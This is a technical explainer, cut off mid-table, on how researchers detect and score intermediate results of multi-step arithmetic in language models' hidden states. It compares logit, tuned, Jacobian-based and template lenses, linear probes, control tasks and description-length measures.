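# Scoring Partial and Distributed Encodings of Intermediate Results in Language Models

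## What is counted when a solution step is said to be encoded?

A language model can solve a multi-step problem without writing down the steps. For example, a large model asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 can reply "49" straight away. It may have computed 21 and then 42, or it may have reached 49 another way, and the reply alone doesn't show which. To find out, researchers take a worked solution and search the model's internal state for the result of each step. A step counts as "encoded" if its result is found, and researchers report the share of steps that are encoded.

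People want this number because it is a rough measure of how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. Developers check models partly by reading their chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer, and that check misses any working that happens elsewhere. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied an extreme case in which they put a row of meaningless dots between a question and the place for its answer. With the dots, the open-weights model DeepSeek V3 went from solving 31% of small systems of equations to solving 61%, but reading the dots reveals nothing about how it did so. Latent reasoning models raise the same worry because they are designed to pass hidden vectors forward in place of written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, searched two such designs, Coconut and CODI,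 for the steps of known solutions, to learn whether the models follow the expected working or something opaque.

### The grid of hidden states

A model reads text as *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words, numbers or symbols. Models differ in how they split text. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum", and some models give every digit its own token. If each word, number and symbol is one token, the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has twelve token positions.

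The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it up through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has two components. Attention lets a position draw on information from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones, while the second component, a multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there. This running total at each position is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the sum, which in simplified form (and without a rescaling step) is

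h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the brackets hold what the two components of each layer add, up to layer ℓ. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed *output matrix* (or unembedding matrix). The product is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and from these scores comes the next token. The model does this at every position, though for the sum only the prediction after "=" matters.

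One prompt therefore produces a grid of vectors, with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell is a *site*, and its vector is a hidden state. A model with 60 layers has 720 sites for the twelve-token sum. For DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues saved the hidden states of 61 layers at roughly 10 to 100 positions per problem. Each state contains 7,168 numbers, and the states for one problem take up about 50 megabytes. Ranking the whole vocabulary produces a list of about 129,000 tokens at each site.

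Attention reaches only the current and earlier positions, so some sites in the grid cannot hold certain results. No site to the left of "17" can hold 21 as a computed result, since nothing at those positions depends on the 17. A computed 42 can appear only from the "2" onward, and a computed 49 only from the "7" onward. All three results are possible at "=".

### Looking for 21

A *reference solution* is a worked solution that someone writes without looking inside the model. For the running sum, it is 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49. The *intermediate values* are 21 and 42, the results that are neither in the prompt nor the final answer.

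Searching for 21 requires a *readout*, a procedure that turns a hidden state into a guess about a value. One kind of readout, a lens, turns the state into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. Another, a probe, is a separate model that learns from examples to predict the value. To search with a lens, we apply it at each site and record where "21" ranks.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this search on the same sum in Claude Opus 4.5, which answers it correctly. They used the Jacobian lens, which ranks tokens by a state's average effect on what the model goes on to write. They tracked the three numbers at the last token, with layers numbered by depth from 0 to 100. None of the numbers appeared in roughly the first third of the model. All three then rose in the ranking together until they separated around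 layer 71: the 21 reached first place, the 42 followed about eight layers later, and the 49 got there only in the final layers. This is a very clean result, and most rules would score it as two steps out of two. But the order of the steps shows only near the top of the ranking, so a loose cut-off would have picked up all three numbers while they were still rising together.

The score also depends on which solution the researcher looks for. Someone who multiplies out the bracket gets 4 × 2 = 8 and 17 × 2 = 34, adds them to get 42, and never needs 21. If a model worked this way, scoring it against the first solution would count a step as missing even though its calculation was complete. On school arithmetic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the original reference solution in a Coconut model built on GPT-2 Small for 54% of the problems it answered correctly. The figure rose to 65% when they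 accepted any of several valid solutions.

### The parts of a detection rule

The ranking at each site covers the whole vocabulary, so "21" will always appear somewhere in it, provided that it is a single token. Researchers must therefore choose a cut-off, such as first place or the top ten. The cut-off is part of the *detection rule*, the complete set of decisions that determine what is counted. The rule also specifies which steps are eligible, which readout to use, which sites to search, and what counts as a match, such as whether "twenty-one" or even 20 is accepted for 21. It also specifies how to combine the findings for single steps into the *headline count*, the figure that the study reports.

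Published rules vary considerably, even for similar problems. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) describes a search for the intermediate result 9 in "2 + 3 * 3 =", a smaller problem similar to the running sum. The table lists its rule alongside the rule Dilgren and Wiegreffe used and the one Brauer and colleagues used for systems of equations.

| Part of the rule | Dilgren and Wiegreffe | Brauer and colleagues | *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* |
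|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible steps | Operands and results of every step, but no operators | One value in the middle of the chain | The product inside the sum |
| Readout | Output matrix | Output matrix, minus the average over examples | Output matrix |
| Sites | Last layer, at the latent positions | Second half of the layers, at all filler positions, with scores added up | Every layer |
| Cut-off | Top 10 tokens | Top 2 numeric tokens | Top 10 tokens |
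| Match | The number's token | The exact number | Any of several written forms, such as "11" or "eleven" |
| Cases in the count | Correctly answered problems, with the whole solution found | Correctly answered problems, with the value found | 4,401 correctly answered prompts |

All three rules use the output matrix but differ in nearly every other row, so percentages from different columns aren't meaningfully comparable.

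Dilgren and Wiegreffe dropped the operators "+" and "×" because they rarely appear in this kind of readout from latent reasoning models. As a result, their rule can show that 30, 40 and 70 turned up in a suitable order, but not that the model got 70 by adding.

### Which steps are eligible

Most rules exclude a step whose value already appears in the prompt, because models carry traces of what they have read whether or not they need it. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) compared the hidden states at the last token of prompts that differed in a single token. Every token that Merin varied left a trace there, even a colour word or a number in an irrelevant added sentence. A 17 at the "=" of the running sum therefore shows little more than that the model has read the sum. Brauer and colleagues also found prompt numbers among the top tokens when the search missed its target. An intermediate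 result can also match a number in the prompt by accident. If the sum ended in "+ 21", a 21 at the last token could be a copy, and the researcher would do better to drop the step or change the numbers.

A count can depend mostly on how it treats numbers that appear in the prompt. The rule of Dilgren and Wiegreffe requires the operands of each step as well as its result, so in its strict version the model's latent tokens must hold copies of numbers from the question. Under that version, with any valid solution accepted, they found a complete solution in 65% of correct answers for the Coconut model on GPT-2 Small, but in only 8% to 17% for their other three models. When operands could come straight from the question, the figure rose to 93% for the Coconut model and to between 65% and 71% for the others. Those three models generally held the intermediate results but not the operands, so their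 low figures mostly measured whether they copied numbers from the question.

The count also excludes the final answer, but for a different reason. If the model answers correctly, the output matrix puts the answer at or near the top of the list at the last layer, because the model answers from that list. Finding it there therefore shows nothing beyond the fact that the model answered correctly. Suppose neither 21 nor 42 appears anywhere and the model simply outputs 49. Including 49 among the eligible steps would give the model a score of one out of three, or 33%, instead of zero out of two. It is more interesting if the answer appears many layers or positions before the model has to write it, but that is evidence about timing rather than intermediate steps.

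A researcher can also narrow the target further, to a single intermediate value. In the equations task of Brauer and colleagues, one problem has the chain 50, 100, 79, 158, 129, and only the 50 appears in the prompt. Of the intermediate values 100, 79 and 158, they scored the 79 because it is the only one with a variable name in the problem. Across such problems, they found the named value in 82% of correct answers. Over the whole chain, from the first number to the answer, the rate ranged from 51% to 97%, with a more generous cut-off of ten places instead of two. The 82% is a fair figure for the named variable but shouldn't be applied to the steps in general.

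### From single steps to a headline count

Even with every other part of the rule fixed, the same findings can yield quite different percentages, any of which an abstract could report as the rate at which the intermediate values "were found". Another task of Brauer and colleagues asks for the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, so the model has to recall both numbers and add them. With 25 dots of filler, the first number was among the top two numeric tokens in 80% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and the second in 48%. The average over the two steps is 64%. The share of problems with both numbers must lie between 28% (if the misses overlap as little as possible) and 48%, and the share with at least one must lie between 80% and 100%. Brauer and colleagues used the strict version, which requires both numbers, and reported 35%, pooled over six kinds and lengths of filler.

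The gap widens as solutions get longer. If a rule finds each step 90% of the time and the misses are independent, it finds every step of a five-step solution in 59% of problems (0.9 to the fifth power).

The count also depends on which problems are included. DeepSeek V3 gets only about a quarter of these element sums right, so a count over correct answers covers a minority of its attempts. The reason for this restriction is that a model that answers wrongly may not have followed any sound solution. However, Dilgren and Wiegreffe found at least one complete reference solution in 24% to 36% of wrong answers when operands from the question were allowed. The steps of a correct solution can evidently be present in a model that then answers wrongly.

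### Three meanings of "encoded"

When a study reports that a model encodes 21, the word can carry three claims of different strength.

In the weakest sense, 21 is encoded if someone could recover it from the hidden state by any method. This alone is not very informative, because if the state holds traces of both 4 and 17, someone can already recover 21 by adding them.

A stronger claim is that the state holds 21 in an easily read form, so that a simple readout gives the number directly. Merin's experiments show that information can be present in the state but hard to read. A probe that could compare ten versions of a question, differing in one digit, identified that digit at the last prompt token 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models and 92% to 97% of the time in a fourth, where guessing would give 10%. A standard probe, given one prompt at a time, identified it 12% to 27% of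 the time, and at best 52% after 45,000 training questions. An ordinary search would therefore mostly have reported the digit missing when it was present, which is one reason to be wary of low counts. Whether a number is easily read also depends on the readout used. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), on how models reason about code, makes the related point that the depth at which an answer appears is relative to the readout.

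The strongest claim, that the model uses the 21 to get to 49, does not follow from either of the weaker claims. Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that ask for the capital of the country that contains a given city, so the model has to work out the country without writing it. At the last token, a probe read the country almost perfectly from layer 12 on, yet replacing the whole hidden state at that token with one from another prompt did not change the answer. Conversely, Lincroft and colleagues note that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

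Nearly all headline counts are evidence for the middle claim, but readers tend to take them as evidence for the strongest. Dilgren and Wiegreffe are careful to call their own evidence correlational. To test whether the model uses the running sum, one could replace 21 with 22 inside the model and check whether the answer changes from 49 to 51.

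## What does each readout tool assume about how a value is stored?

All three detection rules in the last section read hidden states with the model's output matrix. That matrix normally reads the last layer, and a 21 computed in a middle layer may be represented quite differently. Researchers have developed other readouts to deal with this, and each assumes something different about how the model stores a value. One tool can therefore detect a step that another misses, even with the same prompt, sites and cut-off.

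### The formulas

The lenses all take the same form. To read the state h_ℓ at layer ℓ, a lens computes

softmax(W_U · norm(M_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Here M_ℓ is a matrix that maps the state into the last layer's representation, and b_ℓ is a vector the lens adds to every state at that layer. W_U is the output matrix, norm is the rescaling the model applies just before W_U, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The lenses differ only in M_ℓ and b_ℓ.

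| Lens | M_ℓ | b_ℓ | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity matrix (no change) | 0 | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | Learned matrix | Learned vector | Training to match the model's final prediction |
| J-lens | Average Jacobian of the later layers | 0 | Derivatives, averaged over ordinary text |
| R-lens | Average of a simplified Jacobian | 0 | Same as the J-lens, with altered derivatives |

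A linear probe learns its own weights from hidden states for which the researcher already knows the right value, instead of using the output matrix. It predicts a number as w · h_ℓ + b, or chooses from a fixed set of values with softmax(W h_ℓ + b).

A toy example shows why M_ℓ matters. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and at the last layer the direction for "21" is (1, 0) and the direction for "42" is (0, 1). A token's score is the dot product of the state and the token's direction. Now suppose the middle layers store 21 as (0, 1), and the later layers swap the two coordinates. The logit lens would wrongly rank 42 first when applied to the middle state, while a lens whose matrix makes the same swap would rank 21 first.

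### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens works if every layer stores a value in the same direction as the output does. This is roughly true near the top of a model, because each layer adds to a running total and the late totals are close to the final one, but it is less true further down. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's developers found early readouts to be unreliable and to favour certain tokens, and that they found the logit lens fails entirely on some models, such as the older BLOOM and OPT. Dilgren and Wiegreffe avoided this problem by reading only the last layer, but that method can't find a value that the model holds only in lower layers.

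The tuned lens corrects the coordinates by training a matrix and an added vector for each layer so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This assumes that the best translation of a middle state is the one that best predicts the next token. That target is awkward for counting steps, because at the "=" of the running sum, training rewards the lens for showing 49 as early as it can but not for showing 21.

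*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues) found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead in this way. One of the paper's prompts has the answer "red", which the model reaches by working out that the planet in question is Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (on a scale from 0 to 100) it produced only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appeared further down the tuned lens's ranking in some layers, so a loose cut-off might have found it where a strict one would not.

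They also found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix barely changed the state, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the added vector. That vector is the same for every input, so it can't carry information about the specific problem.

The two lenses also give different results on CODI, one of the latent reasoning models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied. The evidence is a single forum post, and much of it concerns one word problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed the intermediate values 8 and 16 in CODI's latent steps, but never 10, which the post gives as the answer. A tuned lens trained on ordinary text tokens showed 10 at the first, third and fifth of the six latent steps. The correct answer is 24 (8 members plus 16 recruits), so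 the 10 is at best the model's own wrong answer, even though the tuned lens result looks like the same skipping ahead.

The result also changed with the training data. A tuned lens trained on the first, third and fifth latent steps showed 10, but one trained on only the third and fifth did not. This is too little evidence to establish where CODI holds its answer, but it suggests that anyone who reports a count made with a tuned lens should say what text or states they trained it on.

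### The J-lens

The J-lens gets its matrix by measuring what the later layers do. If we nudge one number in the state at layer ℓ, every number in the final state shifts slightly. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts per unit of nudge. For a model like DeepSeek V3, with 7,168 numbers per state, each table has about 51 million entries. The J-lens uses the average

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

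over many prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onward. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up a word that the model is disposed to write at some point, even if it isn't the next one.

This involves two approximations. The lens treats the later layers as linear, and it uses one average matrix for every context. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analysed the errors that result. If hidden states followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would equal

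Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where h is the state and y is the average final state from that position onward. This is the least-squares solution, the best that any single linear map from h to y can do. In practice there is one error because the later layers are not linear and another because hidden states are not Gaussian. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank towards the output, which would help to explain why J-lens readouts are so noisy in early layers.

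Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object to the Gaussian starting point, because a few of the numbers in real hidden states are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues do include a term for this gap, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the least-squares picture explains once the gap is large. Ostrow and colleagues instead ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one, they show that the strength of the lens's response is

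‖J v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect that a nudge along v has on the final states. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later token positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c).

The last factor matters most for counting steps. If a direction pushes the model towards "21" in half of all contexts and away from it in the other half, the effects (1, 0) and (−1, 0) average to zero, so the J-lens shows nothing even though the direction has a strong effect every time. Ostrow and colleagues checked their theory on an idealised predictor and a toy transformer. It is still unclear how many intermediate values the J-lens misses this way in a large model.

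How the J-lens is averaged can also matter. Yan and colleagues counted the sites in Qwen3-8B where the lens placed an intermediate concept in its top ten. On order-of-operations prompts, the standard lens did so at 12.8 sites on average. The count rose to 18.3 when they averaged over only the 10% of position pairs with the strongest influence, and fell to 6.2 when they left out each position's influence on itself. They describe this work as in progress, and it covers only one model. Gurnee and colleagues found fairly similar results across several averaging recipes on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, a test it can pass as easily with six sites as with 18.

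### How often each lens finds a known value

Gurnee and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They wrote six sets of prompts with known, single-token intermediates: two-step factual questions, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, non-English prompts, order-of-operations sums, rhyming couplets and misspelled words. They read one position per prompt and recorded how often the intermediate reached the top k at any layer, a rate called pass@k. They combined the rates for different k into one score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the intermediate first.

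The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on the factual questions and the unnamed concepts but substantial on the other four, including the sums. The tuned lens came last and detected almost nothing on the couplets and the unnamed concepts. In those two sets the next token was a line break or a full stop, so a lens trained to predict it was unlikely to show the concept. The researchers who ran this comparison also invented the J-lens, though they released their prompts and code.

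The same study found that the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's own next token. A forum post reports that the J-lens failed on two small models from 2019, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. However, the post also tested next-token prediction, where the J-lens does worse on large models too, and its author didn't look for intermediate values. The author measured how highly each lens ranked the model's next token on 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference.

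In the post's second test, the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. This result is harder to explain away, because averaging over later positions should have helped. The author is a self-described beginner and notes that the logit lens is unusually strong on GPT-2. So the post doesn't refute the claim about intermediates, but it is a reason not to assume that the J-lens is the better tool on very small models.

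The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens designed to reduce the errors that build up towards the early layers. When computing derivatives, it treats the rescaling factor and part of each activation function as constants, and where a layer multiplies two signals, it splits the credit evenly between them. Its developers tested it on every kind of prompt above except the sums, measuring pass@10 at each layer and averaging over layers. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest model of each type, but did better on all the larger ones. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In one question about the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared in the R-lens readout at layer 2 and in the J-lens readout only at layer 14.

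These results also come from a forum post, and averaging over layers gives a lens a higher score for finding a concept early. The J-lens later found most of the concepts that the R-lens found early, so the R-lens's advantage might be much smaller under a rule that accepts a hit at any layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) does provide some outside support for the R-lens. It describes a method for reading longer phrases, built on top of each lens and tested on 2,400 prompts in each of five models. When a hit at any layer in a middle band counted, the target phrase reached the top ten for 54.5% of prompts with the R-lens and 36.6% with the J-lens. Neither test included arithmetic, so it isn't known whether the R-lens would find more 21s and 42s.

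Gurnee and colleagues found little readable content in the first third of the model and couldn't tell whether the model or their lens was responsible. If the R-lens can read concepts at those depths, their lens must be at least partly responsible.

### Probes

A probe assumes that a value is stored in the same direction across all the examples, but it makes no assumption about how the value relates to the vocabulary. It needs labelled examples to find that direction. For the running sum, a researcher would collect hidden states from many sums with different brackets, label each state with the bracket's result, then train the probe on some sums and test it on others.

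This lets a probe find values that the lenses can't read out. To build a simple probe for an unspoken intermediate such as "China", Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states over prompts that implied China through different clues, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Rebuilding each probe from the J-lens directions of 25 tokens accounted for only about 10% to 15% of its variance. Most of what distinguished the intermediates in the hidden states therefore lay outside what the J-lens could read out.

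Each probe can test for only one quantity, which the researcher has to choose beforehand. An undertrained probe can also miss a value that is present, as Merin's probes often did with a single digit.

### Values without a token of their own

The lenses rank single tokens, so they can't rank a concept that the model's vocabulary splits into several tokens. Gong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that leads Llama-3.1-8B to "event horizon" by way of "black hole", where the J-lens ranked "black" eighth. A search for the full phrase "black hole" would miss this. A search for its first token would find it, but would also match the start of "black coffee". *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, deals with this by scoring a name by the first tokens of its main words, then subtracting the hit rate for an unrelated control name.

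In tests by Gurnee and colleagues on 126 prompts, the J-lens did well on one-token intermediates, but its performance fell sharply as length increased to four tokens. They therefore built a "template lens", which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, including words of more than one token. To get a word's direction, they averaged the model's states at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, and adjusted for how states vary in general. The template lens had about the same success rate at every length. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes returned the final answer instead of the intermediate, and it can only find words on its list.

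Gong and colleagues' method builds its own list of candidate phrases for each prompt by having the model complete the first tokens that a lens finds. With the J-lens or R-lens, the full method put the right phrase in the top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. When they added the right phrase to the list by hand, the range rose to 80% to 99%. Many of the misses therefore occurred because the right phrase was not on the list, although the state matched it well. The same problem affects numbers in models that split them into digits.

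### What a miss shows

If 21 doesn't show up in the J-lens readout at a site, 21 is not among the words that this state would, on average, push the model to write. The model may still have the number. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet in one passage, no numbers appeared near the top of the J-lens ranking anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". A count based on the first prompt would have recorded the line length as missing even though the model was using it.

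A miss can also come from a lens that doesn't fit the model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) takes its J-lens from the base version of Olmo 3 7B and reuses it for the later versions without refitting. This keeps the comparison simple, but if further training moved a value to a new direction, the old lens could miss it, and the later model would seem to have lost a step. *Silent Dissent* fitted a new lens for the instruction-tuned version of a Gemma model, although it had one for the base version.

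A researcher can gauge how much a miss means by trying the tool on a case where the value must be present. For the running sum, they could ask the model for 4 + 17 alone, so that it has to produce 21, and see at which layers the readout shows 21. If it shows 21 only in the last few layers, its failure to find 21 in the middle of the longer sum is very little evidence that the value is absent there. If it finds 21 reliably from the middle layers onward, a miss in the longer sum is better evidence that the model didn't hold 21 in the same form there.

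Comparing the J-lens with a linear probe also helps. If the J-lens misses 42 and the probe finds it, the state probably holds 42 in a form that doesn't make the model more likely to write it. But this only follows if the probe detected a stored 42 and hasn't computed it from the 21 and the 2.

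## Could the decoder be working out the step itself?

Researchers also call a trained readout, such as a probe, a *decoder*. Its expressivity is the range of calculations it can carry out. The more expressive a decoder is, the harder it is to tell whether the model or the decoder carried out a recovered step. For example, a probe that outputs 42 may have calculated it from a 21 and a 2.

A decoder of unlimited power would make the count meaningless. The prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" determines every step of its solution, so such a decoder could recover 21 and 42 from the tokens' starting vectors, before the model has computed anything. It would find 100% of the steps in any model, including one that can't add.

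### An addition inside the probe

Even a small decoder can work out the step itself. Suppose the hidden state at "=" has one slot for each first number from 1 to 20, and another set of slots for the second number. For 4 + 17, the slot for 4 in the first set and the slot for 17 in the second each contain a 1, and all the others contain a 0. The model has copied both numbers to this position but hasn't added them.

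Now we train a probe with one hidden layer on many such sums, using the bracket's result as the label. The probe can devote one hidden unit to each pair of numbers:

u(a, b) = max(0, x_a + y_b − 1)

Here x_a and y_b are the contents of the two slots. When the slots hold 4 and 17, the unit for that pair outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and every other unit outputs 0. The probe gets the right answer if it links that unit to the label 21. Covering all the pairs takes 400 units, fewer than the default of 1,000 in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Anyone using this probe would report that the model encodes 21, although the model never added the two numbers.

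Restricting the probe to linear functions doesn't stop it from working out the step itself. A linear probe can add 4 and 17 by weighting each slot by its number. It can't output products this way, because its output always has the form f(a) + g(b). Its outputs for 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 must therefore have the same total as its outputs for 1 × 2 and 2 × 1, but the true totals are 5 and 4. A linear probe that picks the highest-scoring class can still identify products, because it can weight the slots by logarithms, and the sum of two numbers' logarithms is the logarithm of their product.

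### Information and usable information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, put the problem in general form. They were interested in grammar and in BERT, an older language model, but the argument applies equally to numbers. They measure what a representation R holds about a property T by the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

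where H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A standard result, the data-processing inequality, states that processing can only lose information:

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R)) for any function c

Hidden states are a function of the prompt, so they can't hold more information about 21 than the prompt does. If no two prompts produce the same states, the states also determine the prompt, so they can't hold less. Pimentel and colleagues consider this condition mild because two long vectors of real numbers are almost never identical. Under this condition, the states of every layer, taken together, hold exactly as much information about 21 as the prompt does.

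They conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. A probe's average error in bits can only overestimate H(T | R), so a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view, there is no difference between the representation encoding a task and the probe learning it.

The obvious reply is that information is of little use to someone who can't extract it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, an eavesdropper who knows the public key could recover the plain text, so the two texts carry the same information in the classical sense. In practice the encrypted one is useless to her. They therefore define information relative to a set V of permitted decoders:

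H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

In a search for steps, X is the hidden state and Y is the intermediate value. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average error that any decoder in V can reach with the state as input, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error, I_V amounts to R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the total variance.

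Suppose the bracket has 32 equally likely results, or 5 bits of uncertainty. If the best linear probe has 4 bits of error at layer 10 and half a bit at layer 40, the linearly usable information is 1 bit at layer 10 and 4.5 bits at layer 40. The mutual information could be 5 bits at both layers. Computation can create usable information, so the extra 3.5 bits reflect work the model did between the two layers. But the model may only have put 4 and 17 into a form that a linear probe can add, without adding them itself.

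To count steps, we need a score for each case rather than an average. *Pointwise* V-information provides one by comparing the probabilities that the decoder assigns, with and without the state, to the right value. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which uses this measure, notes that the score can be negative, meaning that the right value gets a lower probability with the state than without it.

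The two positions are closer than they look. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on BERT for eleven languages and compared them with probes on fixed word vectors that ignore context. For parts of speech, the BERT probes did better in only five languages. In several others they did slightly worse, which should be impossible because BERT's states determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training good probes with limited data, and they recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously. Xu, Zhao and colleagues offer such a definition, but the researcher must still choose V, the family of allowed predictors.

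### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check whether a probe is too powerful. They worked with ELMo, another older language model, and probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which label each word has. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

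| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are almost identical, so they do not show how much the larger probe can memorise. Selectivity can also reverse the ranking of two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

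For the running sum, a control task would give every pair of numbers a random result, so that (4, 17) might always be 9. The probe with 400 hidden units learns these results as easily as the real sums, so its selectivity is zero and it fails the test. The linear probe that adds its inputs gets every real sum right and nearly every random one wrong, so its selectivity is high and it passes. Control tasks therefore detect memorisation, but not a simple calculation done by the probe. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but that inference is too strong for steps that a probe could calculate.

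Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the original recipe to parts of speech. For numerical targets, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the correct values among the examples and reports

1 − (error on the real values / error on the shuffled values)

If a probe is off by 3 on average and a probe trained on shuffled values is off by 12, the score is 0.75.

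The control can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing scores 0.5 AUROC and perfect ranking scores 1.

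Others dispute what selectivity measures. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. Yet memory is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it had appeared to be the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that random labels are unrelated to the representation. This objection is plausible because a representation that makes a word easy to identify also makes its random label easier to learn.

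### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how accurate a probe becomes and how much effort it needs. They build on the general principle that the shortest description of the data is the best explanation of them (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019).

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for 1,000 sums, but only Alice knows the 1,000 bracket results, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are 32 equally likely results and they ignore the states, she needs 5,000 bits. In the *online* version of the method, they both train the same probe on the results sent so far, and sending the next result takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. If the probe learns to read the value after 50 examples, the total is a little over 250 bits. If it needs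 800 examples, the total is about 4,000 bits, even if its final accuracy is just as high. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) explains that another version, the *variational* one, adds a penalty for the complexity of the probe's weights to the penalty for its errors.

This penalises the lookup table, which needs a training example of each pair before it can give the right answer. Voita and Titov also report that the results are more stable than those of standard probes. But a linear probe needs few examples to learn to add two numbers that the state holds cleanly, so it gets a short description as well. The measure helps even less with a decoder that starts out as a trained language model, because it can already add. If Alice and Bob both have a copy of that model, the online code doesn't include this ability in the description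 length.

### The same decoder on other inputs

A researcher can also retrain the decoder on inputs that can't contain the model's own result and see how well it still performs. Pimentel and colleagues did this with their fixed word vectors, and Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work that used random representations, though each version has its own limitations.

| Decoder's input or target | What success would show | What the control can miss |
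|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors of all the tokens | The decoder can solve the step from the text | The model may have made 4 and 17 easier to add without adding them |
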